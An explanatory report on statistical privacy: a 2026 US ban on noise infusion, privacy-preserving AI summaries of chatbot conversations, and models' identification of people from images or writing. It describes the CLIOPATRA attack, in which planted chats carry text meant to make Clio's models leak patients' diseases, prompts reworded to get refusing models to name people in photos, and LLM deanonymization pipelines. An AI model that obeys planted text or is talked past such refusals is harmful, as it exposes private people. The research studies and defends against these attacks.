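On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce banned the method at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), numbered DAO 216-26, forbids "noise infusion", defined as adding random values to entries in a dataset, in any statistical product. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. They may use suppression (withholding figures) only as a last resort. The order took effect the same day and doesn't override the laws that require confidentiality.

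The ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Bureau had used swapping to protect the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses. Agencies also can no longer add a simpler kind of noise to business statistics, which they had done for decades, according to EIG's *A new threat to economic data*. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials told a statistics conference in August that they could still round figures up or down at random. So agencies may randomly round 42 to 40 or 45, but may not add a random number to it.

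The Census Bureau's article presents the order as a response to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Officials at the conference added that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. This complaint is reasonable, as Monowi shows. By contrast, a reader can see at once what a rounded number or a blank cell leaves out. But a Commerce spokesperson who criticised "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" didn't respond when NPR asked for examples, and Jarosz and colleagues heard anecdotes at the conference but no systematic evidence.

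Opponents reply that banning noise can't produce the same tables with more accurate numbers, because the law still forbids publishing anything that identifies a respondent. PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a joint statement by five professional associations, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded at the conference that they would stop publishing some data.

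The two sides also dispute the motive for the order. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post signed by Abowd and five others, Dwork calls the order political. The post quotes the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, complaining that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. Bureau officials denied any political aim. The noise never hid anyone's answers from the Bureau, so the complaint makes sense only if someone outside the Bureau wants to work out individuals' status from the published tables.

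### What coarsening and suppression protect

Dwork's post includes an example of coarsening that fails. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the staff of any one firm would be illegal, so the agency publishes only totals for pairs of firms. Suppose these are:

- 17 employees in the first town and 29 in the second
- 32 in brewing and 14 in bottling
- 21 in the two firms with public shareholders, which are the first town's brewery and the second town's bottler

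Adding the 21 to the 32 counts the first brewery's employees twice and those of the other brewery and the second bottler once each. Subtracting the second town's 29 leaves 24, which is twice the first brewery's count, so it has 12 employees. The counts for the other three firms follow by subtraction.

The example relies on exact totals, but the order also allows rounding. If the agency rounded every total to the nearest ten, the same calculation would show only that the brewery has between 3 and 16 employees. But the rounded bottling total, which the first calculation didn't need, rules out any number below 8. Each extra table can narrow the range further. Dinur and Nissim's theorem doesn't require the errors to be random, so rounding that is small compared with the square root of the number of people fails in the same way once an attacker has enough answers.

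Suppression has a similar problem, because readers can recover a hidden count by subtraction. If a county has 100 farms and its three villages have 57, 40 and 3, hiding the 3 achieves nothing while the other figures are public. The agency also has to hide a second village's count, even though that count needed no protection.

| Remedy | What it protects | What an attacker can still learn | What users lose |
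|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with differential privacy | Each person's record, up to a stated limit across all tables | Facts about the group, and much about individuals if epsilon is large | Accuracy in small groups, and some figures look absurd |
| Coarsening | Detail within each group or range | Individual values, by combining overlapping totals | Separate figures for small places and groups |
| Suppression | The hidden figure, if the agency hides enough others | The hidden figure, by subtraction from totals | Whole figures, mostly for small places |

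Small communities are worse off under all three methods. With noise, their figure may be wrong, and with the other two, they may get no figure of their own. A county planner who adds up many small areas is usually better off with noise, because much of the random error cancels out, whereas missing figures can't be added. None of the three methods provides the exact population of a single village.

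### Where the 2030 census stands

In 2025 a Census Bureau working group compared ten methods for protecting each block's population count, including suppression, rounding and swapping. It chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee, and the Bureau's data policy committee adopted that choice while keeping state totals exact. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* now carries a notice that its contents are out of date.

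The Bureau has not yet announced a replacement. It plans to publish trial tables for comment in mid-2027. At the August conference, officials pointed out that the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd expects that most mapmakers would find the coarsened data unusable.

The census may also collect less data. Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials revive a bid to alter the U.S. census* that the administration proposed in September 2026 to stop asking about race and ethnicity. Jarosz and colleagues describe leaked planning documents that cite the ban on noise as a reason to drop those questions. A new administration could revoke the order in 2029, but by then the Bureau will have finished its 2028 dress rehearsal, the last full test before the count.

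## AI systems that report only patterns across many users

Companies that run chatbots want to know what people use them for, but the chats contain private information such as medical questions, business plans and family disputes. Some companies therefore have a language model read the chats and show analysts only descriptions of groups of chats. These descriptions are aggregate outputs, like census tables, but many are sentences, so companies can't protect them just by adding random numbers, as they could with counts.

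The best-documented system of this kind is Clio. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced it in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

### From a chat to a group description

Clio takes a random sample of chats through five steps:

1. A small, cheap model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details.
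2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups chats whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few chats or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
5. Another model rates each summary from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes summaries that score below 3.

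In one public chat that Tamkin and colleagues use as an example, someone asked how to make a father character for the game Minecraft. The chat ended up in a group called "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to such rich descriptions, so they used several imperfect layers of protection and tested the result. In a sample of 5,000 chats with Claude, the rating model gave about 10 per cent of the raw chats a 1 or 2, the scores for the most identifying text. That share fell to 1.5 per cent after the first step, and no final summary scored 3 or lower. This is good evidence that Clio removes names and similar details from ordinary chats. But the scale measures how easily a text identifies someone, not how sensitive it is, so a summary about a serious illness can score 5.

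The way summaries are written also affects how much they leak. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and phrases in 3,000 synthetic chats and searched the group summaries for them. When the summaries quoted example chats, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted text (96.2 per cent) leaked some of it. Mehta then required at least 25 chats per group and added a filter for emails, phone numbers and similar patterns. With these changes, none of the planted text leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

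The minimum group size probably prevented few of the leaks. All 32 remaining groups contained planted text. If they were the same groups as before, at least 30 had leaked without the defences, so the filter must have stopped nearly all of those leaks. Mehta had written some of the filter's patterns to match the planted text. Real chats are harder to filter, because people can describe someone recognisably without giving an email address or a number. Clio's summaries don't quote chats, so the 96.2 per cent figure doesn't apply to Clio.

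### When one party supplies the rest of the group

A minimum group size protects someone only if the reader doesn't control the other members. Suppose a clinic summarises any group of at least 50 patients, and 49 of the patients in a group of 50 work for the same newspaper. The journalists know their own records, so anything unfamiliar in the summary must come from the fiftieth patient. The summary's existence also reveals that this patient is in the group, because the clinic wouldn't publish one for 49 people. When a system summarises chatbot conversations, one person can create the same situation by writing the other 49 chats.

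In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether this works against Clio. The paper was first published in March and is due to appear at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's service. They used a language model to write 100 medical chats from synthetic patient records, and mixed these with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. The adversary had to find out which disease each synthetic patient had.

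The adversary knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had the list of possible diseases. It knew which models the system used and the minimum group size. It could plant chats and read the published summaries. The planted chats resembled the patient's chat so that the software would group them together. They also included text meant to make the models pass on private details.

Annamalai and colleagues tested four families of models in the copy. They also tested a cautious adversary who answered only when a summary matched the known details and contained a disease.

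| Models in the copy | Correct when the adversary always had to answer | Chats for which the cautious adversary answered | Cautious answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

As a baseline, a language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly 22 per cent of the time. The headline result of up to 65 per cent comes from Qwen models, which Anthropic didn't design Clio's instructions for. With Claude, the cautious adversary learned 17 diseases out of 100, which is still a serious failure because the adversary could tell which answers to trust.

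Clio's other layers didn't make up for the weakness of the minimum group size. When Claude wrote the short descriptions in the first step, 49 per cent of them still included the disease. In a further test, the adversary knew five symptoms and read the correct disease from 163 summaries across the four families. The rating model scored none of these summaries below 3 and gave more than half a 5. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. The layers therefore missed the same kind of disclosure, so adding more of them helps less than it would if they failed independently.

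Clio's instructions mention names and addresses but not diseases. Annamalai and colleagues answer this possible objection by saying that Anthropic's privacy claims are much broader than those instructions. They also extracted 56 of 100 secret software access keys, but their test chats made this easier by explicitly asking for the key to appear unchanged.

The attack weakens as the number of chats grows. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious adversary learned the disease from 26 per cent of the target chats when the sample had 1,000 other chats, 8 per cent when it had 10,000, and 2 per cent when it had 100,000. In larger samples, the patient's chat was less likely to land in the planted group. The answers were still always correct, but with 100 targets, 2 per cent is only about two chats. Guessing from five symptoms was also easier, and 53.2 per cent of guesses were correct.

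A higher minimum would force the adversary to plant more chats. An adversary who doesn't know the minimum can plant extra chats to be sure of reaching it, but this makes the patient's chat less likely to be read, because the summarising model reads only a sample of each group. If it reads 50 chats from a group with 1,000 planted ones, the chance that the patient's chat is among them is about one in twenty.

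### The dispute over who could plant the chats

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. By their account, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and commented on how feasible the attack was. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and limits on access to Clio.

In August, Anthropic (2026) announced the results of a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies of Claude's users. The researchers came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Claude answered each team's questions about roughly 250,000 chats from April and May. The researchers received only group summaries and percentages, which Anthropic also published.

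Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an outside audit that the company had also commissioned. Anthropic gave the summaries and a written threat model to a privacy lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The lab re-identified nobody and found no violation of the threat model, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation because the link didn't reveal who used the project, but it still plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

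The threat model assumes a capable outsider who knows how the system works, reads everything Anthropic publishes and uses public information and the best AI models. Under this model, a recovered count is harmful only if it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation. For example, if a summary of 100 chats reports low frustration in 70 per cent and medium in 29 per cent, a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

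The threat model also excludes planted chats, which Anthropic considers possible but thinks would take effort "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, so an adversary wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the study addressed. The planted chats would also have to survive random sampling, end up in the same group and get past automated and human review.

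Annamalai and colleagues answer that a researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance. The main obstacle would then be the number of chats, which they say could reach the millions. They cite an Anthropic report as evidence that malicious actors already operate at that scale. They argue that an audit should assume a stronger adversary than the one that seems most practical today.

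Anthropic's best argument is that it samples chats at random. In the experiment, the patient's chat was always in the data. If Anthropic sampled one chat in 1,000, an adversary would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's chat would still be missing 999 times out of 1,000. Planting chats is therefore a poor way to learn about one chosen person. It might work better for an adversary who would accept any of thousands of victims, but Annamalai and colleagues attacked one chat at a time.

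The audit can't settle the dispute, because the Imperial team worked from finished summaries and couldn't plant chats in the data beforehand. A better test would let auditors plant their own chats, along with chats from an invented victim, before a real study begins. Neither side has reported such a test.

### Systems with a formal guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does a similar job to Clio but satisfies differential privacy. It uses noise when it forms the groups and adds noise to each group's size before applying the minimum size. A model then picks up to five keywords for each chat from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. Because that model never receives the chats, instructions hidden in them can't reach it.

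The guarantee makes the results much less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania captured 72 per cent of the simplified version's topics and produced about 3,700 groups. At the strongest, it captured 8 per cent and produced about 300.

Even the strongest setting gave a loose privacy guarantee. Its parts add up to a total epsilon of 5, so someone who began with even odds that a particular chat was in the data could become up to 99.3 per cent sure of it. Language models asked to compare individual summaries from the two systems preferred Urania's in 62 to 70 per cent of cases. But when they scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is little evidence that the summaries were useful.

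Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, using the list of diseases as its keywords. At an epsilon of 25, the cautious adversary's answers were right 48 per cent of the time with Claude models, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the adversary could no longer trust it. At an epsilon of 50, the answers were right 65 per cent of the time with Claude and 100 per cent with Qwen. Both epsilon values are far too high for the formal limit to be meaningful in practice.

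Google has since used Urania with a much stronger guarantee. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, so someone starting with even odds could become at most 51 per cent sure that a given conversation was included. Much of the guarantee's strength probably comes from random sampling, which made any one conversation unlikely to be in the sample.

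The study still produced roughly 800 groups and could report, for example, that nearly 80 per cent of requests about social media trends involved people. However, the noise made it impossible to compare prompt length and complexity precisely across categories.

Both Google guarantees cover a single conversation. If someone had 20 conversations about the same illness, the limit of 0.04 per conversation would add up to 0.8, which would let an observer's confidence rise from 50 to 69 per cent.

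Analysts who know their questions in advance can keep more detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sorts chats into categories chosen to answer those questions, then releases an artificial table with similar statistics and a formal privacy guarantee. A language model answered 53 to 63 per cent of factual questions about WildChat correctly using SHIP's table, compared with 6 to 7 per cent using Urania's summaries. Chen and colleagues note that Urania was meant for open-ended exploration, so the test favoured their system. SHIP did no better at an epsilon of 10 than at 1, although the higher setting adds less noise, which suggests that noise didn't limit its accuracy.

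Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote the papers on CLIOPATRA, Urania and SHIP, so the strongest criticism of Clio comes partly from a developer of rival systems. This is a reason to replicate the measurements independently, though it doesn't undermine them.

### Errors nobody can see, and a version that can identify accounts

Keeping the chats hidden also makes the system's mistakes harder to catch, as Anthropic concedes. In the pilot, the researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groups when Claude applied them to its own users' chats, which are less casual. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had misled the model.

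A model that must answer a question about every chat will answer even when the chat contains no evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a study of attitudes to running, in which Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Real findings depend on similar judgements. The Stanford team reported that people delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of the chats, but readers can't check which tasks Claude counted as consequential.

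When Anthropic staff checked Clio in 2024, they could read the chats, and they found that about 3 per cent of the chats didn't clearly belong in their group. The check covered only what the chats were about, not the judgements about users' feelings or Claude's behaviour that the Oxford study examined.

Anthropic can also lift the restriction for its own safety work. Its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that a separate version for this work produces results that staff can link to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this version drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and only a few authorised staff can see the results. Anthropic used this version to find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. No single chat broke the rules, so staff might never have found the network by checking chats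 one at a time.

When a research study finds groups that break Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its safety team. Those results don't identify any accounts, but the company still has the version of Clio that can find them.

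## Describing people without naming them

Many chatbots will describe a stranger in a photograph, including their hair, clothes and expression, but decline to say who it is. Anthropic's Clio also leaves out names, but it merges many chats into one summary, which makes individuals harder to identify. A photograph often shows only one person, so its description lacks that protection. The rule against naming people protects that person only if the model follows it and nobody can work out the name from the description.

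### Models trained not to name a face

According to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, to refuse requests to identify someone or to judge whether two pictures show the same person. The model also refused most questions about traits such as age and race, and questions that a picture can't answer, such as what job someone has. In internal tests, it refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify people, and its accuracy at naming them was zero. The test pictures showed celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who were included to represent less public people.

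That figure is three years old and comes from OpenAI's own test questions. OpenAI gave no separate figure for users who deliberately try to get a name out of the model.

Anthropic still has a rule of this kind. *Vision*, its current developer guide to sending pictures to Claude, states that Claude can't be used to name people in images "and refuses to do so". Other developers allow more, at least for famous people. In July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named Barack Obama from a 2008 campaign photograph, as did models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined. Rewording the instructions got both to name him, and the same rewording got them to name Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. It didn't get them to name a man who isn't famous, and GPT-4.1 replied that it didn't know.

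A model's refusal to name someone is not evidence that it can't identify them. Refusal training changes which answer the model gives, but it can leave in place what the model learned from captioned pictures on the web. People the model never learned to recognise are safer, because no prompt can extract their names, but this protection comes from their obscurity and the rule doesn't add to it.

*Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, which Webster and Furon published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, measured how often models that refuse to name people can still identify them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both refused plain requests for a name. Webster and Furon then disguised the request, gave each model one picture per person and collected about ten names each time. The names included the correct one for 52.5 per cent of 4,000 people with GPT-4o and 33.5 per cent with Gemini.

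Most of the suggested names were wrong, so Webster and Furon used a second model to discard doubtful ones. When they set it so that 95 per cent of the remaining names were correct, they still had names for 22 per cent of the people with GPT-4o and 19 per cent with Gemini. These rates are high for a restriction that looked complete when the models were asked directly. The people tested were well represented in web data, and a private individual would usually be much harder to name this way.

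Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused plain requests to name people in pictures, while its later 2.5 Flash named Obama at once. The two tests used different pictures and questions, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, this kind of restriction can weaken without any attack, because the developer can relax it in the next version.

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning faces. The makers of DataComp, a large public collection of captioned pictures, blurred the faces before training models on it. Webster and Furon still extracted names from those models. Using ordinary head shots, they got names from one model for 36 per cent of people at 95 per cent accuracy. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they cropped the pictures tightly to the face, and to 0.25 per cent when they kept the surroundings but blurred the face heavily. The model apparently needed both the face and its surroundings.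 They conclude that the blurring in the training data was probably too weak.

Training a system to refuse also restricts only that system. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 recognised people who appear in many online pictures, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Clearview AI and PimEyes, two services built for face search, can identify far more people, so someone with access to either doesn't need to trick a chatbot.

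### What refusal rates measure

Open models, which anyone can download and retrain, vary a great deal in how often they refuse. *PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 open models 20 questions about each of 200 faces, including the person's name, eye colour and passport number. The set had equal numbers of famous people, moderately known people, people with almost no trace online and AI-generated faces. InternVL3 14B refused about 96 per cent of the questions and Qwen2 7B about 32 per cent.

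On average, the models refused 60.6 per cent of questions about famous people and 69.0 per cent about little-known ones. For names alone, the figures were 47 and 76 per cent. Some of this difference may come from the models failing to recognise little-known people, rather than from greater care for their privacy. One of the three scoring methods counted replies containing phrases such as "I am unable" as refusals, so a model that failed to recognise a face could score as well as one that withheld a name. The models also refused 66.4 per cent of questions about the AI-generated faces, which do not belong to real people.

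When the models did answer questions about AI-generated faces, 6.5 per cent of their answers contained personal information, all of it made up. One open model gave a specific address. An invented address can belong to a real household, so the answer can endanger people who have no connection to the image.

Refusal rates can also exaggerate a failure. One rewording of the questions cut Qwen3 8B's refusal rate from about 71 to 12 per cent, but Shahariar and colleagues found personal information in only 2.3 per cent of the answers the model then gave. For someone in a photograph, it matters more how often the model reveals a correct private fact, which none of these percentages measures directly.

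The models refused requests for numbers and addresses more often than questions about appearance. They refused 90 per cent of requests for a US social security number, but only 40 per cent of questions about race and 14 per cent about gender. Appearance is also what a model is most likely to mention unasked. *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Swetha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called PRISM to detect this. It covers age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight, but not names. Each model first gets direct questions about these traits, then open requests, such as to describe everyone in the picture in as much detail as possible.

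Most of the open models answered nearly all the direct questions about people's traits. OpenAI's o3 refused those about race and gender but answered those about age, weight and eye colour. The open models also revealed much of the same information in their open-ended descriptions. By GPT-4's scoring, LLaVA-v1.5 revealed gender in over 99 per cent of its descriptions, and Gemma revealed age in nearly 99 per cent. A filter on questions can't catch traits that a model reveals when it answers a harmless question.

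The two automatic judges in this test often disagreed about which answers were refusals. GPT-4 classified none of InternVL3's answers to questions about body weight as refusals, while Gemini classified 95.9 per cent of them as refusals. A gap this large makes any single refusal rate hard to interpret, including those from other studies that rely on one judge.

To keep a model from learning to mention people's traits, Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite LLaVA's training data, replacing words such as "woman" with "person" and answering questions about physical traits with a refusal. They then trained the same kind of model on the rewritten data. On average across the five traits, the share of open descriptions that left a trait out rose from 43 to 90 per cent by GPT-4's scoring, and from 42 to 79 per cent by Gemini's. This is a much larger improvement than a list of forbidden questions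 could achieve, although the model still mentioned eye colour and weight fairly often. Its performance on general picture tests stayed about the same.

### Clues outside the face

A model that is banned from matching faces can still give a reader enough to find someone by describing the rest of the picture. A hotel receptionist may wear a badge with a surname. A footballer's shirt number identifies the player to anyone who knows the team and the season, and a reader who knows the school can find the person captioned "our new head teacher".

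AI agents that search the web can follow such clues themselves. *SkillRubric* (2026), a method for improving agents that work with pictures, includes written guidance for identifying someone when the image alone isn't enough. The agent collects clues about the person's relationships, institutions and dates, draws up a few candidates, and accepts one only if that person fits all the clues. The picture is one piece of evidence among several. A model trained to refuse questions about faces might not extend that refusal to this task.

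A photograph's setting can reveal private information even when the photograph shows no people. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which leading models inferred private attributes from such pictures with 76.4 per cent accuracy. In another test, OpenAI's o3 identified the correct metropolitan area for 99 per cent of users' photographs by combining details such as street layout and building style. Half of its first guesses were within about 5.5 kilometres of the true location. That is not precise enough to identify a home, but it narrows a search from a country to a few neighbourhoods.

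Context can also mislead models. When shown the poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film in July 2025, Gemini named all four actors correctly. Models from Meta and Mistral recognised the title but listed actors from earlier versions.

A description written to be useful to a reader can also serve as a crude substitute for a face, linking two pictures of the same person before anyone knows the name. *Addressing the ID-Matching Challenge in Long Video Captioning* (2025) describes an experiment with captions of 100 photographs of ten well-known people, in which GPT-4o had to judge from the text alone whether two captions described the same person. It did much better when it relied only on the person's features, because shared activities and settings led it to confuse different people. One test in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) replaces a person's reference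 photographs with a paragraph about their hair, clothing, accessories and build, and the model has to recognise the person from that paragraph.

### How few details single someone out

Suppose a description contains five attributes, and one person in 20 has each of them. If the attributes are independent, meaning that having one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the share of people with all five is

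(1/20)⁵ = 1/3,200,000.

In a city of 800,000 people, the expected number of other residents who fit the description is 0.25, and there is a 78 per cent chance that nobody else does. Among eight billion people, about 2,500 would fit. Each further attribute of this kind divides the number by 20, so eight attributes in total would usually be enough to single out one person in the world.

Real attributes are correlated. For example, someone who wears hospital scrubs is more likely than average to carry a staff pass and to be on the street at six in the morning. Suppose the first two attributes are independent, but half of the people who have both also have the third, half of those have the fourth, and half of those have the fifth. The share with all five is then 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in 3,200. About 250 people in the city would fit, a thousand times as many as simple multiplication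 gives.

Correlation between traits can also make the person described easier to identify. If one resident in 20 is over 80 and one in 20 rides a skateboard, multiplying the two rates gives one in 400 who fits both descriptions. The true share is far smaller, so an 82-year-old skateboarder is much easier to find than the calculation suggests. In the census attack, too, the residents most at risk were those who differed from their neighbours.

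Some ordinary facts about a person are nearly independent of each other. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to uniquely identify 87 per cent of the US population. A rough calculation shows why. In a district of 8,000 people with ages spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and gender. On average, only 0.14 other residents share a given person's combination, so there is an 87 per cent chance that nobody else has it.

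To learn the name of someone a description singles out, a reader needs a list that contains both the name and the same attributes, or needs to see the person somewhere that reveals their name, such as at their front door. But a reader who wants to follow someone may not need a name, only a way to tell that person apart from the people nearby. In a station with 500 people, two independent attributes, each shared by one person in 20, would leave about one other match on average. A third such attribute would reduce that average to 0.06.

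### Tracking by clothes and build

Veritone, an American video-analysis company, sells a product called Track that follows people in this way. An investigator chooses attributes such as build, hair, clothing and accessories. The software finds matching people in recorded footage and arranges the sightings in a timeline. *MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2025 that Track had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024.

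Track avoids many limits on face recognition because of how legislators define biometric data. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, covers scans of face geometry but explicitly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. That law applies to companies, not police forces, but it shows how a definition based on the face leaves out other ways of recognising someone.

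Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, presented Track as a way to help find suspects where the law doesn't allow investigators to track faces. It also works when a face is hidden, and Steelberg hoped it would also clear innocent people. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that Track raises many of the same privacy problems as face recognition and allows surveillance on a scale never possible before.

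Both sides describe the same capability. A detective could always search footage for a man in a red jacket, and sometimes the search would show that he was elsewhere. The time this took limited how many people the police could follow, and software removes most of that limit. A change of clothes defeats a search for a red jacket, but it doesn't help someone whom cameras follow home from a demonstration the same evening. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* also cites methods that use pose to recognise people after they have changed clothes. A ban that covers only face recognition therefore doesn't achieve its purpose if that purpose is to stop the authorities from following people around a city.

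### From a nameless profile to a name

Written descriptions have the same weakness. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models could identify people known only from their writing. The first experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each member's posts, removing names, links and account handles but keeping details such as institutions, demographics and interests. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web.

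The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. A company that released similar profiles with the names removed would give outsiders the same kind of information the agent started with.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 interviews in which scientists talked about using AI in their research. The interviews came from a set of 125 that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent identified nine scientists, apparently correctly, and misidentified two others. In the other 22 cases it refused or gave no answer. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, and they acknowledge that they can't fully verify them.

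For larger experiments, they replaced the agent with a pipeline of four stages. First, a language model extracts personal details from hundreds of posts by an anonymous account, for example that its owner teaches chemistry in Leeds, keeps bees and once lived in Oslo. Next, software finds the candidates with the most similar profiles, using the same kind of numerical comparison as Clio. A stronger model then reads the 15 to 100 closest candidates and picks the best match. Finally, the system ranks its matches by confidence, so that the attacker can act on only the surest.

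The results depend on how sure the attacker wants to be of each match. Precision is the share of the attacker's matches that are correct. Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attacker matches correctly. The table gives recall at 99 per cent precision. The older method adapts a well-known attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| What the attack linked | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
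|---|---|---|---|
| 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to their comments in other film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 5,000 Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

Most of the gain in the first row came from having a model read the candidates, since the search stage alone achieved only 4.4 per cent. The film forums were harder because the attack used only opinions about films, and the two halves of a user's activity shared an average of 2.5 films. At 90 per cent precision, the attack matched 3 per cent of users whose two halves shared one film and 48 per cent of those whose halves shared ten or more. Each extra detail that people post makes them easier to match.

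These figures probably overstate the danger to careful users. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower for people who are. They also cite a study of anonymised court decisions in which even the best language models struggled to identify the parties.

Every person in the table had a match among the candidates, which an attacker can't normally assume. Suppose that for every 1,000 people who have an account among the candidates, an attack matches 450 correctly and 5 wrongly. It also produces a false match for 1 per cent of people who have no account there. If everyone has an account, precision (the share of matches that are correct) is 99 per cent. If only one person in ten has one, the attack makes 90 more false matches for every 450 correct ones, and precision falls to 83 per cent. If only one in 100 has one,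 precision falls to 31 per cent.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their Reddit attack could keep 90 per cent precision and still find about 9 per cent of those who did. To reach that precision, the attack could wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the people without an account to find. The experiment included only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low, so the data can't support the estimate. The finding that the attack works well when most people have a match is much better supported.

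### Defences against matching

Websites can slow the attack by limiting how fast anyone can download posts, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports. These measures don't affect copies that others already hold. Model developers can watch for misuse and train models to refuse, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because every stage of the pipeline resembles ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. In the experiment that linked Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones, the model did decline to summarise 83 users' comments, but it did so because the comments contained inappropriate content.

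The data holder can also rewrite the text before releasing it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method in which models with web search first try to identify the speaker in an interview and record which details fitted the person they found. Another model then uses that record to decide which details to protect. This is more promising than deleting names and email addresses, because it targets the combination of facts that led to the match. But when a scientist describes a research project, the content itself may identify the scientist, and removing it would leave little worth publishing.

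Differential privacy doesn't easily solve the problem either. Its usual forms protect tables and statistics, whereas a released interview is one person's record. Adding enough noise to hide whether that person was included would also obscure most of what they said.

### What blind users gain, and what others could do

Descriptions of people are valuable to anyone who can't see them. Be My Eyes, a service for blind and low-vision people, tested GPT-4V from March 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. One was grateful for descriptions of family members who had died.

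Early restrictions blocked much of what models could say about people, even without naming them. The Decoder reported in 2023 that one GPT-4 picture service still described the surroundings but no longer described people, and blurred their faces. OpenAI then planned to let Be My Eyes describe faces and other features without giving names.

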